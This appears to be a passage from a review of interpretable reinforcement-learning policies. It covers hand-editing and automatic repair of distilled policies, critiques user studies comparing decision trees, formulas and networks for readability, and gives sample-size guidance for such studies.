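The tree revealed the policy's reliance on the opponent's paddle only because that feature had the right name. If the object detection software had labelled the paddle as the ball, the tree would have seemed to follow the ball, and a reader would have found nothing wrong. A formal proof has the same weakness because it depends on the input numbers being correct.

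### Editing a program by hand

For the same problem in Pong, Kohler and colleagues didn't need to retrain anything. In their 2024 work on INTERPRETER, one of the six tests in the Pong program used the opponent's height:

```
if Enemy.y <= 0.25:    # before
if Ball.y <= 0.25:     # after
```

The edited program played the original game as well as the unedited one, and it kept its score in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The change was easy because the two heights are nearly always the same, so the old threshold still worked. Replacing a feature with one on a different scale would also require finding a new threshold.

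In Seaquest, the fault was in the reward. The player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for killing enemies and none for picking up a diver. Both the network and the program therefore left the divers they had collected underwater. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: go up
```

The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. The new rule overrides every rule below it, including those for dealing with sharks, and the number of rescues doesn't measure the effect of overriding them. Delfosse and colleagues faced a similar problem in Kangaroo, where agents punched monkeys for points and never reached the baby kangaroo they were supposed to save. They solved it by adding a reward for getting closer to the baby and retraining the agent.

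Kohler and colleagues also improved a Tennis policy by distilling two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and adding a test to choose between them. The combination did better than a single 64-node program.

Researchers who knew the games and the programs well made these edits. Other researchers have tested whether ordinary participants can edit a teammate's policy during play. Editing also cannot make up for a missing input, such as the oxygen level in Seaquest.

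### Repairing a cart-pole policy and copying it back

Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, tried using repairs to a program to improve a network. They started with a network that played cart-pole badly and distilled it into a tree with VIPER. They then edited the tree so that the cart moved in the direction the pole was leaning, and made further changes to produce a nearly optimal version. Finally, they trained new networks to copy each tree and improved those networks with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows average returns out of 200:

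| Version | Tree | Network copied from the tree | Network after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.3 | 10.6 | 38.7 |
| After the first repair | 104.0 | 66.0 | 79.0 |
| After further repairs | 200.0 | 185.0 | 176.8 |

The repaired trees gave the networks a much better start, but copying the trees into networks lost part of the improvement. Any proof about a repaired tree would also not apply to the new network, which is a different policy. Bhupatiraju and colleagues chose a poor policy for a task whose solution is well known, so the experiment doesn't show that people could find a subtle fault in a good policy.

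### Repairing a policy automatically

In many tasks, the action just before an accident isn't the one to change. A car may already be going too fast to stop, so the policy has to brake several steps earlier. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automated the search for the right step. Their method works on policies that divide the states into cells and take one action in each:

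1. Calculate all the states the system could reach, overestimating where necessary, until some of them might be unsafe.
2. Look for a different action that avoids the danger.
3. If there isn't one, go back a step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
4. Change the action only in the cells that need it, then verify the policy again.

Step 4 is necessary because a repair can send the system into states it didn't reach before. Two repairs may also require different actions in the same cell, a conflict the method has to resolve before it changes the policy. If the method can't find a repair, it returns "unknown", which doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe policies in three simulated control tasks. These policies were logic circuits trained directly on the task, not distilled programs, and nobody had to read the circuits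 to repair them.

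## Comparing kinds of policy with human readers

The researchers who repaired the Pong and cart-pole programs could follow them, but other readers might find a tree no easier to follow than a formula. Papers on readable policies often state that user studies have established that trees are easier to follow than formulas and neural networks, but most of the works they cite didn't test any readers.

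### What the usual citations contain

A common citation is the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (Freitas, 2014). Freitas discusses the strengths and weaknesses of five kinds of classifier: decision trees, rules, decision tables, nearest-neighbour methods and Bayesian networks. He summarises a few experiments by other researchers but ran none himself, and he warns against measuring comprehensibility by model size alone.

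Four older works often appear beside it. In *On the Importance of Comprehensible Classification Models for Protein Function Prediction* (2010), Freitas, Wieser and Apweiler argue that biologists need models they can understand. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) reviews existing measures of comprehensibility and proposes a new measure of how well a model agrees with expert knowledge. Despite its title, it is not a user study. *Building Comprehensible Customer Churn Prediction Models with Advanced Rule Induction Techniques* (Verbeke, Martens and colleagues, 2011) compares algorithms that predict which customers will leave a company. *Selected Techniques for Data Mining in Medicine* (Lavrač, 1999) surveys methods and medical applications. None of the four tested people's understanding of a tree, a formula and a network.

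Lipton's essay doesn't support the claim either. Silva and colleagues cite it when they describe decision trees as the standard technique for interpretable machine learning. Ringer and Tokic (2026) cite it as a human-subject study, although Lipton tested no readers.

The claim could still be true without a citation, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### Experiments with classifiers

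Studies that test readers on classifiers are relevant to policies because working out a policy's action in one state is the same task as working out a classifier's answer for one case.

In their *Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues gave 51 graduate students problems to solve with four formats: decision tables, which are grids listing combinations of conditions with the answer for each; binary decision trees; ordinary if-then rules; and oblique rules, which test weighted sums. The students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and they preferred the tables. They answered more slowly and less accurately when the models were larger.

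Trees didn't come first in one of the best-known comparisons of formats. That experiment didn't use a neural network, and oblique rules were the only format that resembled a formula.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) did find an advantage for trees over rules in *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, but their evidence was a survey of opinions. Participants found simpler models more understandable on only one of the two datasets.

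*What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) covers only trees, but in much more detail. The researchers asked 69 people 98 questions about trees. For some questions, people had to give the class of a case. For others, they had to say which feature values would have to change to alter that class, or whether a general statement about the data was true according to the tree.

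Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and the number of branches at each test. The best predictor of difficulty was the depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to reach to answer the question. This suggests that someone looking up a single action in a policy may cope with a large tree if the path to that action is short. However, the trees in the study were small enough to show in a survey, so applying the result to a much larger tree is a guess.

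People have trouble with rule lists when they have to describe a whole model. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared an ordered rule list with a decision set, whose rules each apply independently, in a test of 47 students. Both models diagnosed diseases from patients' characteristics.

| Task | Accuracy with decision set | Accuracy with rule list |
|---|---|---|
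| Answer multiple-choice questions | 97% | 82% |
| Describe the patients who receive a given diagnosis | 81% | 17% |

With the rule list, students answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly but could rarely describe in general which patients the model would give a diagnosis. Describing them meant combining each relevant rule with the negation of every rule above it. Different algorithms produced the two models, so the order of the rules may not explain the whole gap. Even so, readers can evidently answer specific questions about a model well without being able to summarise it.

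In the largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed people a formula, a linear model that predicted the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Across experiments with 3,800 participants in total, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict.

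However, they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and participants who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers overloaded them. Making a policy readable may therefore not help people catch its errors, since these participants missed more mistakes even though they understood the formula better. The study also shows that a formula can be easy to trace if it is short enough, which the usual ranking of trees above formulas doesn't account for.

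### A tree, a rule list and a simplified network

Silva and colleagues ran an experiment on policies that comes much closer to testing the usual claim. In an online questionnaire, they gave each of 15 participants one of the team's hardened cart-pole trees, a hardened rule list for the same task and a simplified neural network.

For each policy, participants saw five states and worked out what the agent would do in each. They then rated their agreement with statements about the policy, such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" and "The model is difficult to understand", from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree). The researchers also timed them.

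Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished the five states significantly faster with them:

| Compared with the network | Ratings | Time for five states |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Higher (t = 6.02) | Shorter (z = −4.07) |
| Rule list | Higher (t = 4.24) | Shorter (z = −5.23) |

Statistics further from zero indicate a clearer difference from the network. The tree therefore had the bigger lead over the network in ratings, and the rule list in speed, but Silva and colleagues report no test comparing the tree with the rule list. The kind of policy had a significant overall effect on the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12) and the times (Q(2) = 26), with p < 0.0001 for both.

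The result for time is very consistent for such a small sample. Friedman's test ranks each participant's three times from shortest to longest. With 15 participants and three policies, its statistic, Q, would be 30 if the policies ranked in the same order for everyone, and about 2 on average if the kind of policy made no difference. The reported Q of 26 means that the order was similar for nearly everyone. Q doesn't measure how much time the tree saved, and Silva and colleagues plotted the average times and ratings without printing the numbers.

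A more serious gap is that Silva and colleagues didn't report how many of the participants' predictions were right. They asked participants to predict five actions for each policy but tested their hypotheses on ratings and times. Cart-pole has only two actions, so a participant who guessed would finish first and still get about half of the answers right. Ratings can't stand in for accuracy, since high ratings didn't go with better performance in the neurology study by Gombolay and colleagues.

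Participants in the experiment also worked with a simplified version of the network that Silva and colleagues had trained. To spare them a frustrating calculation, the researchers binarised the weights and left out the activation functions, the fixed curves that units normally apply to their sums. When participants saw the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up on it. These responses suggest that the experiment understates how much harder a real network is to trace.

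But the simplification also changes what the experiment compared. Without activation functions, a network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, which always reduce to one weighted sum for each action. The participants were therefore tracing a linear policy laid out as a network. The result is better evidence of how trees compare with formulas than of how they compare with neural networks, and the formula wasn't in its simplest form.

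A linear cart-pole policy can be much shorter. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a paper on distilling networks into trees and formulas, give this one:

```
score = 0.508 + 0.892 × position + 5.57 × velocity
      + 38.7 × angle + 5.94 × angular_velocity
```

The agent rounds the score to the nearest valid action, where 0 means left and 1 means right. If the cart and pole are motionless, with the cart at the centre and the pole leaning 0.05 radians to the right, the score is about 2.44, so the agent pushes right. If the pole leans equally far to the left, the score is about −1.43, so the agent pushes left. A reader needs to do four multiplications and one comparison. Participants might have traced this line almost as quickly as the tree, and Silva and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence against this.

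The three policies differed in more than their form. The hardened tree kept the pole up longer than the hardened rule list, so they made different decisions. Because the experiment used only one policy from each class, it can't separate any effect of the class on speed or ratings from the effect of the particular policy, including its length.

### Trees that drive on a motorway

Paleja and colleagues did measure accuracy when they tested the tree policies (ICCTs) they had trained to drive simulated cars. The 34 participants, aged 25 on average, saw a policy and a list of input values and calculated the two numbers the policy would output, one for acceleration and one for changing lanes.

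Each participant did this for a tree, a tree written out in paragraphs, and a neural network. They answered three questions about each policy, with different inputs, and could get at most six numbers right per policy. They also rated each policy on a 13-item questionnaire.

Paleja and colleagues varied two other things between participants. Only some of them saw a picture of the traffic. Some worked on policies for a multi-lane ring road, and others on policies for a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan with three entry ramps and three exits.

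On the Interstate 94 task, participants calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and rated it more interpretable (p < 0.001 for both). The written version did about as well as the tree on all three measures. Results on the ring road were similar.

This is better evidence than the cart-pole study provides, because the researchers measured whether participants' answers were correct. The evidence is weaker for accuracy than for speed, though, and again the paper shows the average scores only in charts. Each participant worked on only one of the two roads, so the Interstate 94 results presumably come from about half of the 34 people.

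The sizes of the policies matter a great deal here, but Paleja and colleagues don't state them when describing the study. For Interstate 94, they had trained trees with two to eight leaves and networks with 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters. Nobody could calculate the largest network's output by hand in a survey, so participants probably saw a small one.

A small network can have about as many parameters as a good tree. The best tree for Interstate 94 had four leaves, with two features in each formula, and 49 parameters, while the smallest network had 46. The tree earned a return of 911 and the network 907. In ten test episodes, the tree attempted no unsafe lane changes and the network attempted 13. If participants saw policies of about these sizes, the tree's advantage with them came from how much of the policy they had to use, not from its total length. To find one output, a reader of the tree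 applies two tests and one leaf's short formula, but a reader of the network uses nearly every number.

It is also unclear how much the task measured understanding. A participant who knows nothing about driving can follow two tests and add up a formula. The picture of the traffic would help someone who was thinking about what the car was doing, but Paleja and colleagues found no significant benefit, and accuracy and ratings were slightly lower with the picture for all three kinds of policy. Long calculations also make errors more likely, so part of the network's lower score may reflect mistakes in arithmetic.

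Participants were fastest and most accurate on the first of the three questions, although Paleja and colleagues had expected them to improve with practice, especially with the tree. The researchers suggest that people may have got tired, or that the first question may have been easier because it came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars around. Three questions are too few to tell us much about someone who supervises an agent for hours, but there was no sign that tracing a tree gets easier with repetition.

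Paleja and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how interpretability depends on the depth of the tree or the number of features in its formulas. Their study compared a tree with a network and didn't compare small trees with large ones.

### One Ms. Pac-Man study in two papers

Two recent papers from the same line of work each report a human study of a decision tree that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports a study with 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* (Qian and colleagues) reports one with 50. In both studies, participants looked at a tree and worked out its action in four states. The researchers recorded their answers and times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

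The two papers describe the study in almost the same words, and the questions printed in *ReShap* seem to belong to the earlier paper's tree. In both papers, a neural network first reduces the game's screen to 16 numbers, called features 1 to 16. The earlier tree contains this path:

```
if feature_12 <= 14173.283
   and feature_4 <= 2304.729
   and feature_2 <= 6694.608: take action 7
```

All four questions in *ReShap* give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. In one, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. All three are below the thresholds, so the earlier tree takes action 7.

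The tree in *ReShap* begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but none of the questions gives a value for feature 13. The features in the paper's worked examples for Ms. Pac-Man are also far smaller, with none above 13. Most likely, both papers describe one study, perhaps with 20 participants added later, and everyone read the earlier tree. Counting the papers as two independent results would be a mistake.

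If so, the study gives no evidence about how readable the newer tree is. Qian and Zhao fitted their tree to 36 selected states, one for each pair of the game's nine actions, whereas for *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues fitted a tree to all the states that the network visited over many episodes.

Whichever tree the participants read, the study included no formula, network or second tree to compare it with. *ReShap* shows the answers, times and trust ratings only as charts, without stating an accuracy rate or an average level of trust. Neither paper mentions the human study when discussing its results. Qian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". They acknowledge that testing one tree on one game is a limitation, and they list comparing different kinds of policy as future work.

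Participants could have answered every question correctly without understanding anything about how the agent plays. Feature 12 has no known meaning, so a reader can check whether 6,892.513 is below 14,173.283 but can't tell whether a ghost is nearby. The inputs completely fail Lipton's requirement that they have an intuitive meaning, and the tracing task can't detect this.

The trust ratings have a similar problem. Both papers describe people watching pairs of clips, one of the network playing and one of the tree, and rating their trust in each. But according to the experimental details, participants gave their ratings after the four tracing questions. Comparing a few unnamed numbers with thresholds gives people little basis for deciding whether to rely on the tree's play.

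*ReShap* also presents one tree for people to read and evaluates another. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees down to three levels to make them legible, but measured returns with the full trees. The full Ms. Pac-Man tree almost exactly matched the return of the network it came from. A person tracing the printed version is reading a different policy, whose return the paper doesn't report.

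### From one action to a whole policy

In experiments by Silva and colleagues and by Paleja and colleagues, readers worked out a single action faster with a small tree than with a small or simplified network. They were also more accurate with the tree in the one experiment that reported accuracy. Andrew Silva and Matthew Gombolay worked on both studies, so no independent team has confirmed the result yet. The evidence that trees are easier than formulas is weaker. It comes mainly from a linear policy in the form of a network, and the classifier experiments suggest that a formula with two features is also easy to trace.

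Nobody in these studies read a tree as large as those distillation often produces, such as Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree, which has hundreds of tests. Piltaver and colleagues' result gives some reason to hope that people could still trace one action through such a tree, if they can find their way around it on paper or on a screen, but no reason to expect that they could describe how the agent behaves.

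Researchers would have to ask about many states at once to do that. Participants could read a cart-pole tree and say whether the agent ever pushes away from the side the pole is leaning towards, or describe the states in which it does. They could also look for a fault that the researchers had planted. Piltaver and colleagues asked some similar questions about classifiers, but none of the policy studies above did. This gap matters because people can have one skill without the other, as did the students who read a rule list in the experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

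## Comparing ways of presenting a policy, and what readers think they understand

The studies that compared trees with networks used policies that differed in both behaviour and form. In a 2024 experiment, Tambwekar and Gombolay instead presented a single policy in four ways. Participants predicted its actions best with a decision tree, but they rated a simplified text more useful.

### One driving policy in four forms

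The policy drives a car through traffic on a simulated three-lane highway. It is a full tree of depth 3, with seven tests and eight outcomes. It came from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified for earlier research, so it isn't a distilled tree. The 231 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each saw the policy in only one form:

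- **Tree:** a diagram of the decision tree.
- **Basic text:** a paragraph generated from the tree with a template.
- **Modified text:** the same content in simpler language, with indentation.
- **Program:** if-else statements in pseudocode.

All four forms were exact, so fidelity played no part in the results.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips, and after each they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence in the answer. Finally, they repeated the four tasks with one form of the policy to read. Using the policy this way is harder than tracing a tree from a list of numbers, because readers have to judge from a video which of the policy's tests the traffic meets.

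Tambwekar and Gombolay combined the answers and the confidence ratings into one score:

score = (sum of c × d after reading) − (sum of c × d before reading)

Here d is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). This table works through an invented participant:

| Clip | Before reading | After reading |
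|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 | Right, confidence 0.8: +0.8 |
| 2 | Wrong, confidence 0.4: −0.4 | Right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 |
| 3 | Wrong, confidence 0.8: −0.8 | Wrong, confidence 0.4: −0.4 |
| 4 | Right, confidence 0.2: +0.2 | Right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 |
| Total | −0.4 | +1.6 |

The score is 1.6 − (−0.4) = 2.0, on a scale from −8 to 8. This participant got one more answer right and became less sure of the answer that was still wrong.

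The score is higher when people are confident in their right answers and doubtful of their wrong ones, which matters for anyone who has to decide when to take over from a car. But it can rise even if their predictions don't improve. Suppose someone gets the same two clips right before and after reading, and starts with a confidence of 0.6 in every answer. If their confidence afterwards is 1 in the right answers and 0.2 in the wrong ones, they score 1.6. The number of correct answers is therefore a useful check.

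Participants with the tree got 1.14 more of the four predictions right than those with the basic text, and 1.26 more than those with the modified text. The 95 percent interval for the difference from the modified text runs from about 0.5 to 2.0, so it is fairly clear that the tree did better, but uncertain by how much. Confidence-weighted scores were also 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the modified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program. Tambwekar and Gombolay don't report a significant advantage for the tree over the program, which has the same branching structure.

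### Useful in their opinion

After making their predictions, participants filled in a questionnaire with statements about usefulness, such as "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance". Participants given the modified text rated usefulness significantly higher than those given the tree or the program, although they had predicted fewer actions correctly than those given the tree.

The tree was unpopular in some respects, but participants rated it and both texts as easier to use than the program. The form of presentation had no significant effect on trust.

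Some of the comments help explain the program's low ratings. One participant called it "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them second-guess their first choice. A participant with the tree said it drew their attention to the other car that mattered most to the policy. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), also quotes someone who struggled with the tree and wanted animated instructions showing the rules at work on the video. Better instructions alone might therefore raise the tree's ratings.

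Factors unrelated to the explanation also affected participants' opinions. In the introductory video, some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the same policy was driving in both versions. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent, but they were no worse at applying the explanation.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also report that participants with little computer science experience had relatively better prediction scores with the modified text than with the tree or the program. This result describes how the gap between the forms changes with experience. Beginners may still have scored higher with the tree or the program, so the result doesn't establish that they should get text.

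Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. If each group had a similar mix, those 46 alone can't explain the tree's average lead of 1.26 correct answers, because they would have needed an average lead of more than six correct answers on a four-question test. So participants without this experience probably also predicted more actions correctly with the tree than with the modified text, though their lead may have been smaller.

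The text in this experiment was exact because it came from the tree itself, but text from a language model may not be. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, a language model turns one state's path through a distilled tree into an explanation. Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations than with those from the comparison methods, and found them as helpful as an expert's. But the same research found that lay readers struggle to notice invented facts in an explanation. If people overrate simple text even when it is correct, a high rating is weak evidence that the text is accurate.

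### Five programs in one language

Tambwekar and Gombolay presented the same policy in different forms. Bashir and colleagues instead asked people to read different policies written in the same programming language. They collected the answers to check an automatic measure of readability called the LINT score, but the answers are also informative in themselves.

Thirty-three people from one computing department read five programs for Karel, a simulated robot used to teach programming. After a tutorial and some review questions, they rated how interpretable each program was, from 1 to 5. They then picked the video that showed what each program does. Choosing correctly requires some idea of how the robot behaves over a whole episode, so this task tests more than the ability to trace a single action.

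| Program | Task | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | Find a marker on a staircase | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | Find a marker in a maze | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | Put a marker in each corner | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | Put a marker in every cell | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | Add a marker to each one in the bottom row | 3.09 | 31% |

Participants' accuracy on TopOff was less than half that on StairClimber, even though the same search method produced all five programs and earlier papers had presented programs like these as interpretable. If each question offered four videos, guessing would give 25 percent accuracy, so participants may have understood very little of the TopOff program.

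StairClimber is short and does the same thing on every step of the staircase:

```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left, move, turn right, move
```

TopOff is longer and has loops inside other loops:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if there is a marker here:
        while the right is clear: move, move
        put down a marker
        while the left is blocked:
            turn left, move, turn left, move, turn right
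    move
```

The program's behaviour is simpler than its code suggests. Karel starts in the bottom left corner of an empty grid. If it faces along the bottom row, it always has the edge of the grid on its right and open space on its left, so neither of the inner loops ever runs. The program then just walks along the row and adds a marker wherever it finds one. A reader can see this only by combining the code with the layout of the grid. Because the two loops don't affect the reward, the search did not favour programs without them.

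Ratings and test results did not match here either. Seeder had the lowest rating, but participants chose the right video for it more often than for FourCorners or TopOff. Some said they could easily rule out some of the Seeder videos, so its 66 percent score probably overstates how well they understood the program. A multiple-choice test needs plausible wrong answers, which for a policy might show the behavior a reader would expect after overlooking one condition or misunderstanding one loop.

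### Programs padded with useless code

In the second study, 60 people from another computing department read programs for the strategy game MicroRTS. The programs were two originals and a padded version of each, with extra code that didn't change the program's behavior. The padding increased the length from 11 lines to 23.

| Program | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|
| First program, original | 3.90 | 55.5% |
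| First program, padded | 3.40 | 49.2% |
| Second program, original | 3.90 | 58.7% |
| Second program, padded | 3.19 | 39.6% |

The padding significantly lowered the ratings of both programs, but it made no significant difference to how often participants chose the right video. People may still have understood the padded programs less well. A fall from 58.7 to 39.6 percent would matter a great deal in practice, but the study was too small to tell whether it was due to chance. A real difference in ratings is also easier to detect, because a rating on a five-point scale carries more information than a single right or wrong answer.

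Padding is useful in experiments because it changes a program's length without changing its behaviour. In the Karel study, the longer programs also solved different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences in ratings and accuracy.

### Playing alongside a readable teammate

A reader who has to act at the same time has less attention to spare for the policy. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using a computer-controlled teammate in the building game Minecraft. The teammate gathers materials and makes some of the parts for a house that the human player builds. The researchers designed its policy by hand as small decision trees with four leaves each. One tree predicts what the human is doing, and another uses that prediction to choose an action.

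In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game being played under three conditions: with no explanation, with a short phrase stating the teammate's current action and its guess about the human, and with the full trees shown and the active path highlighted. The researchers interrupted every two minutes to ask about the current situation and what the teammate takes into account. The hardest questions were about what the teammate would do next, what it would do if the situation were different, and what would have to change for it to take a particular action.

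Neither explanation helped people describe the current situation, which they could already see. Both helped them understand how the teammate made decisions, and the trees helped more than the phrase. The trees also significantly improved people's predictions of what the teammate would do, compared with no explanation. These questions cover counterfactuals as well as single actions, so they are better evidence of understanding than a tracing exercise.

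Better understanding didn't lead to faster building in the second experiment. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, each built the house three times, once under each condition. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built it alone.

| Players | With the short phrase | With the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Faster than with no explanation | No faster than with no explanation |
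| Experts | Slower with explanations than without (both kinds combined) | Slower with explanations than without (both kinds combined) |

Novices were also significantly faster with the phrase than with the trees. Experts, meaning people skilled at Minecraft rather than at reading trees, were slower when the display showed both trees than when it showed only the one that chose the action. The researchers suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative teammate, so reading about the teammate took more time than it saved.

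The players had been told that they would play with three different teammates, but all three ran the same program. Both experts and novices rated the teammate with visible trees as more intelligent than the one with no explanation, and felt closer to it, even though the display made the experts build more slowly.

The split into experts and novices came from the data, and both groups were small, so the opposite effects in the two groups need confirmation. If they are confirmed, even a four-leaf tree can be too much to read during a fast task. The same tree might still be useful before or after the task, when the reader doesn't have to act quickly.

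### Letting people edit the policy

In the games Pong and Seaquest, researchers corrected distilled programs by hand. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested whether ordinary participants could improve a policy in a similar way. Their 50 participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more points.

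The researchers assigned ten people to each of five conditions:

| Teammate's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Tree | The participant could edit the tree |
| Tree | The teammate trained for five more minutes, then the participant saw the new tree |
| Tree | The participant saw the tree but couldn't change it |
| Tree | The participant didn't see the tree |
| Neural network | The participant saw nothing |

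The trees came from reinforcement learning and had only two or three leaves after pruning. In the editor, participants could add tests up to a depth of four, choose different actions or change the probability of each action in a leaf.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, participants who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved from round to round. In the other kitchen, editing gave no significant advantage and no group improved significantly. Looking at the tree without editing it gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen.

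The neural teammate did best overall. It beat every tree condition in the kitchen with the barrier. In the other kitchen, it beat all of them except the editable tree, where the difference wasn't significant. The network was already a stronger player than the tree, so these results don't show that people work better with policies they can't read. With simulated partners, it had scored 403 to the tree's 315 in the kitchen with the barrier, and 295 to 171 in the other. A simple handwritten strategy of sharing ingredients scored 408 in the latter kitchen, so neither the network nor the tree had learned to cooperate well there.

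Editing also suited some people better than others. In the second kitchen, participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more. Usability ratings for the editor averaged 58 but ranged from below 35 to above 75. In the first kitchen, some participants who used the editor eventually outscored everyone who played with the network, although the editing group did worse overall.

With ten people per group, a study can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so finding no benefit from looking at the tree is weak evidence that there is none. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't expect a readable policy to improve teamwork unless people can do something with what they read.

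### Measuring prediction as well as opinion

Anyone testing a readable policy should ask readers to predict its actions or find its faults, and record their opinions separately. In the driving and Minecraft studies, relying on ratings would have led to the wrong conclusion about which presentation helped people perform better. Opinions still matter, because people may refuse to use a policy they find confusing.

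The order of the questions matters too. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study of policy summaries in which 20 participants were told how accurate their answers had been before they gave ratings. This feedback gives people a better basis for their opinions, but the ratings then partly repeat the test results and no longer show how useful a summary seems to someone without that feedback. A researcher could ask for ratings both before and after giving the results.

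A prediction test also needs a baseline. Most people know how cars behave, and could predict many of a sensible driving policy's actions without reading it. Tambwekar and Gombolay accounted for this by testing participants before showing them the policy. Including states where the policy does something unexpected also helps, because general knowledge gives the wrong answer there.

Finding faults may be the more relevant skill for people who will supervise a policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that tested whether explanations help them identify why an agent did something undesirable. Researchers could test this skill with a distilled tree by changing a single threshold and asking people to find the fault.

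### Choosing the readers and the sizes

The results for novices and experts make it risky to test one kind of reader and design for another. Most participants in the Karel, MicroRTS, Minecraft and Overcooked-AI studies were in their late teens or twenties, and many were students or had some technical background. Their results may not apply to an experienced nurse or a power grid operator, who would know far more about the task and perhaps less about code. Researchers who expect experience to matter should also define the groups in advance and recruit enough people for each. The driving study had 46 people with computer science experience, which left only about a dozen for each form.

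The policies should also vary in size. The trees in these studies had eight leaves on the highway, four in Minecraft and two or three in Overcooked-AI before editing. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled, which plays perfectly, has 385. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the size of their explanations. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* concludes that only controlled user studies can show whether pruning helps readers.

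For a fair comparison, a researcher could prune only the tests whose two leaves give the same action. This shortens the tree without changing the policy, so any difference in readers' performance must come from the presentation. Padding a program with useless code also leaves the policy unchanged, but makes the program longer.

### How many readers a study needs

Suppose that a researcher gives two versions of a policy to two separate groups, asks each person one question, and compares the shares of correct answers, p₁ and p₂. The number of people needed in each group is about:

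n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With the factor 7.84, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level. For the second MicroRTS program, the shares were 0.587 and 0.396. The sum in the brackets is 0.482 and the squared difference is 0.0365, so n is about 104.

| Correct answers in the two groups | People needed per group |
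|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 58.7% and 39.6% (second MicroRTS program) | 104 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55.5% and 49.2% (first MicroRTS program) | about 980 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many participants. The trial with 70 participants had 33 in one group and 37 in the other, which is about enough to distinguish 80 percent from 50 percent on a single question, but not 70 percent from 50 percent.

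One way to reduce these numbers is to show every program to every participant, as Bashir and colleagues did, so that each person serves as their own comparison. If a person's answers about the two versions are unrelated, this design needs roughly 110 people in total to detect the larger MicroRTS difference, instead of 208 in two groups. It needs fewer if people who get one version right tend to get the other right too. Even so, 60 people were probably too few. This design also has a drawback, because someone who has worked out the original program may recognise its behaviour in the padded version.

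The other way to reduce the number of people needed is to ask each person more questions. Four answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of four people, because a careful reader tends to do well on every question. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, asking four questions would reduce the number of people needed per group from 104 to about 50. Extra questions also let the researcher cover more of the policy, including its rare states.

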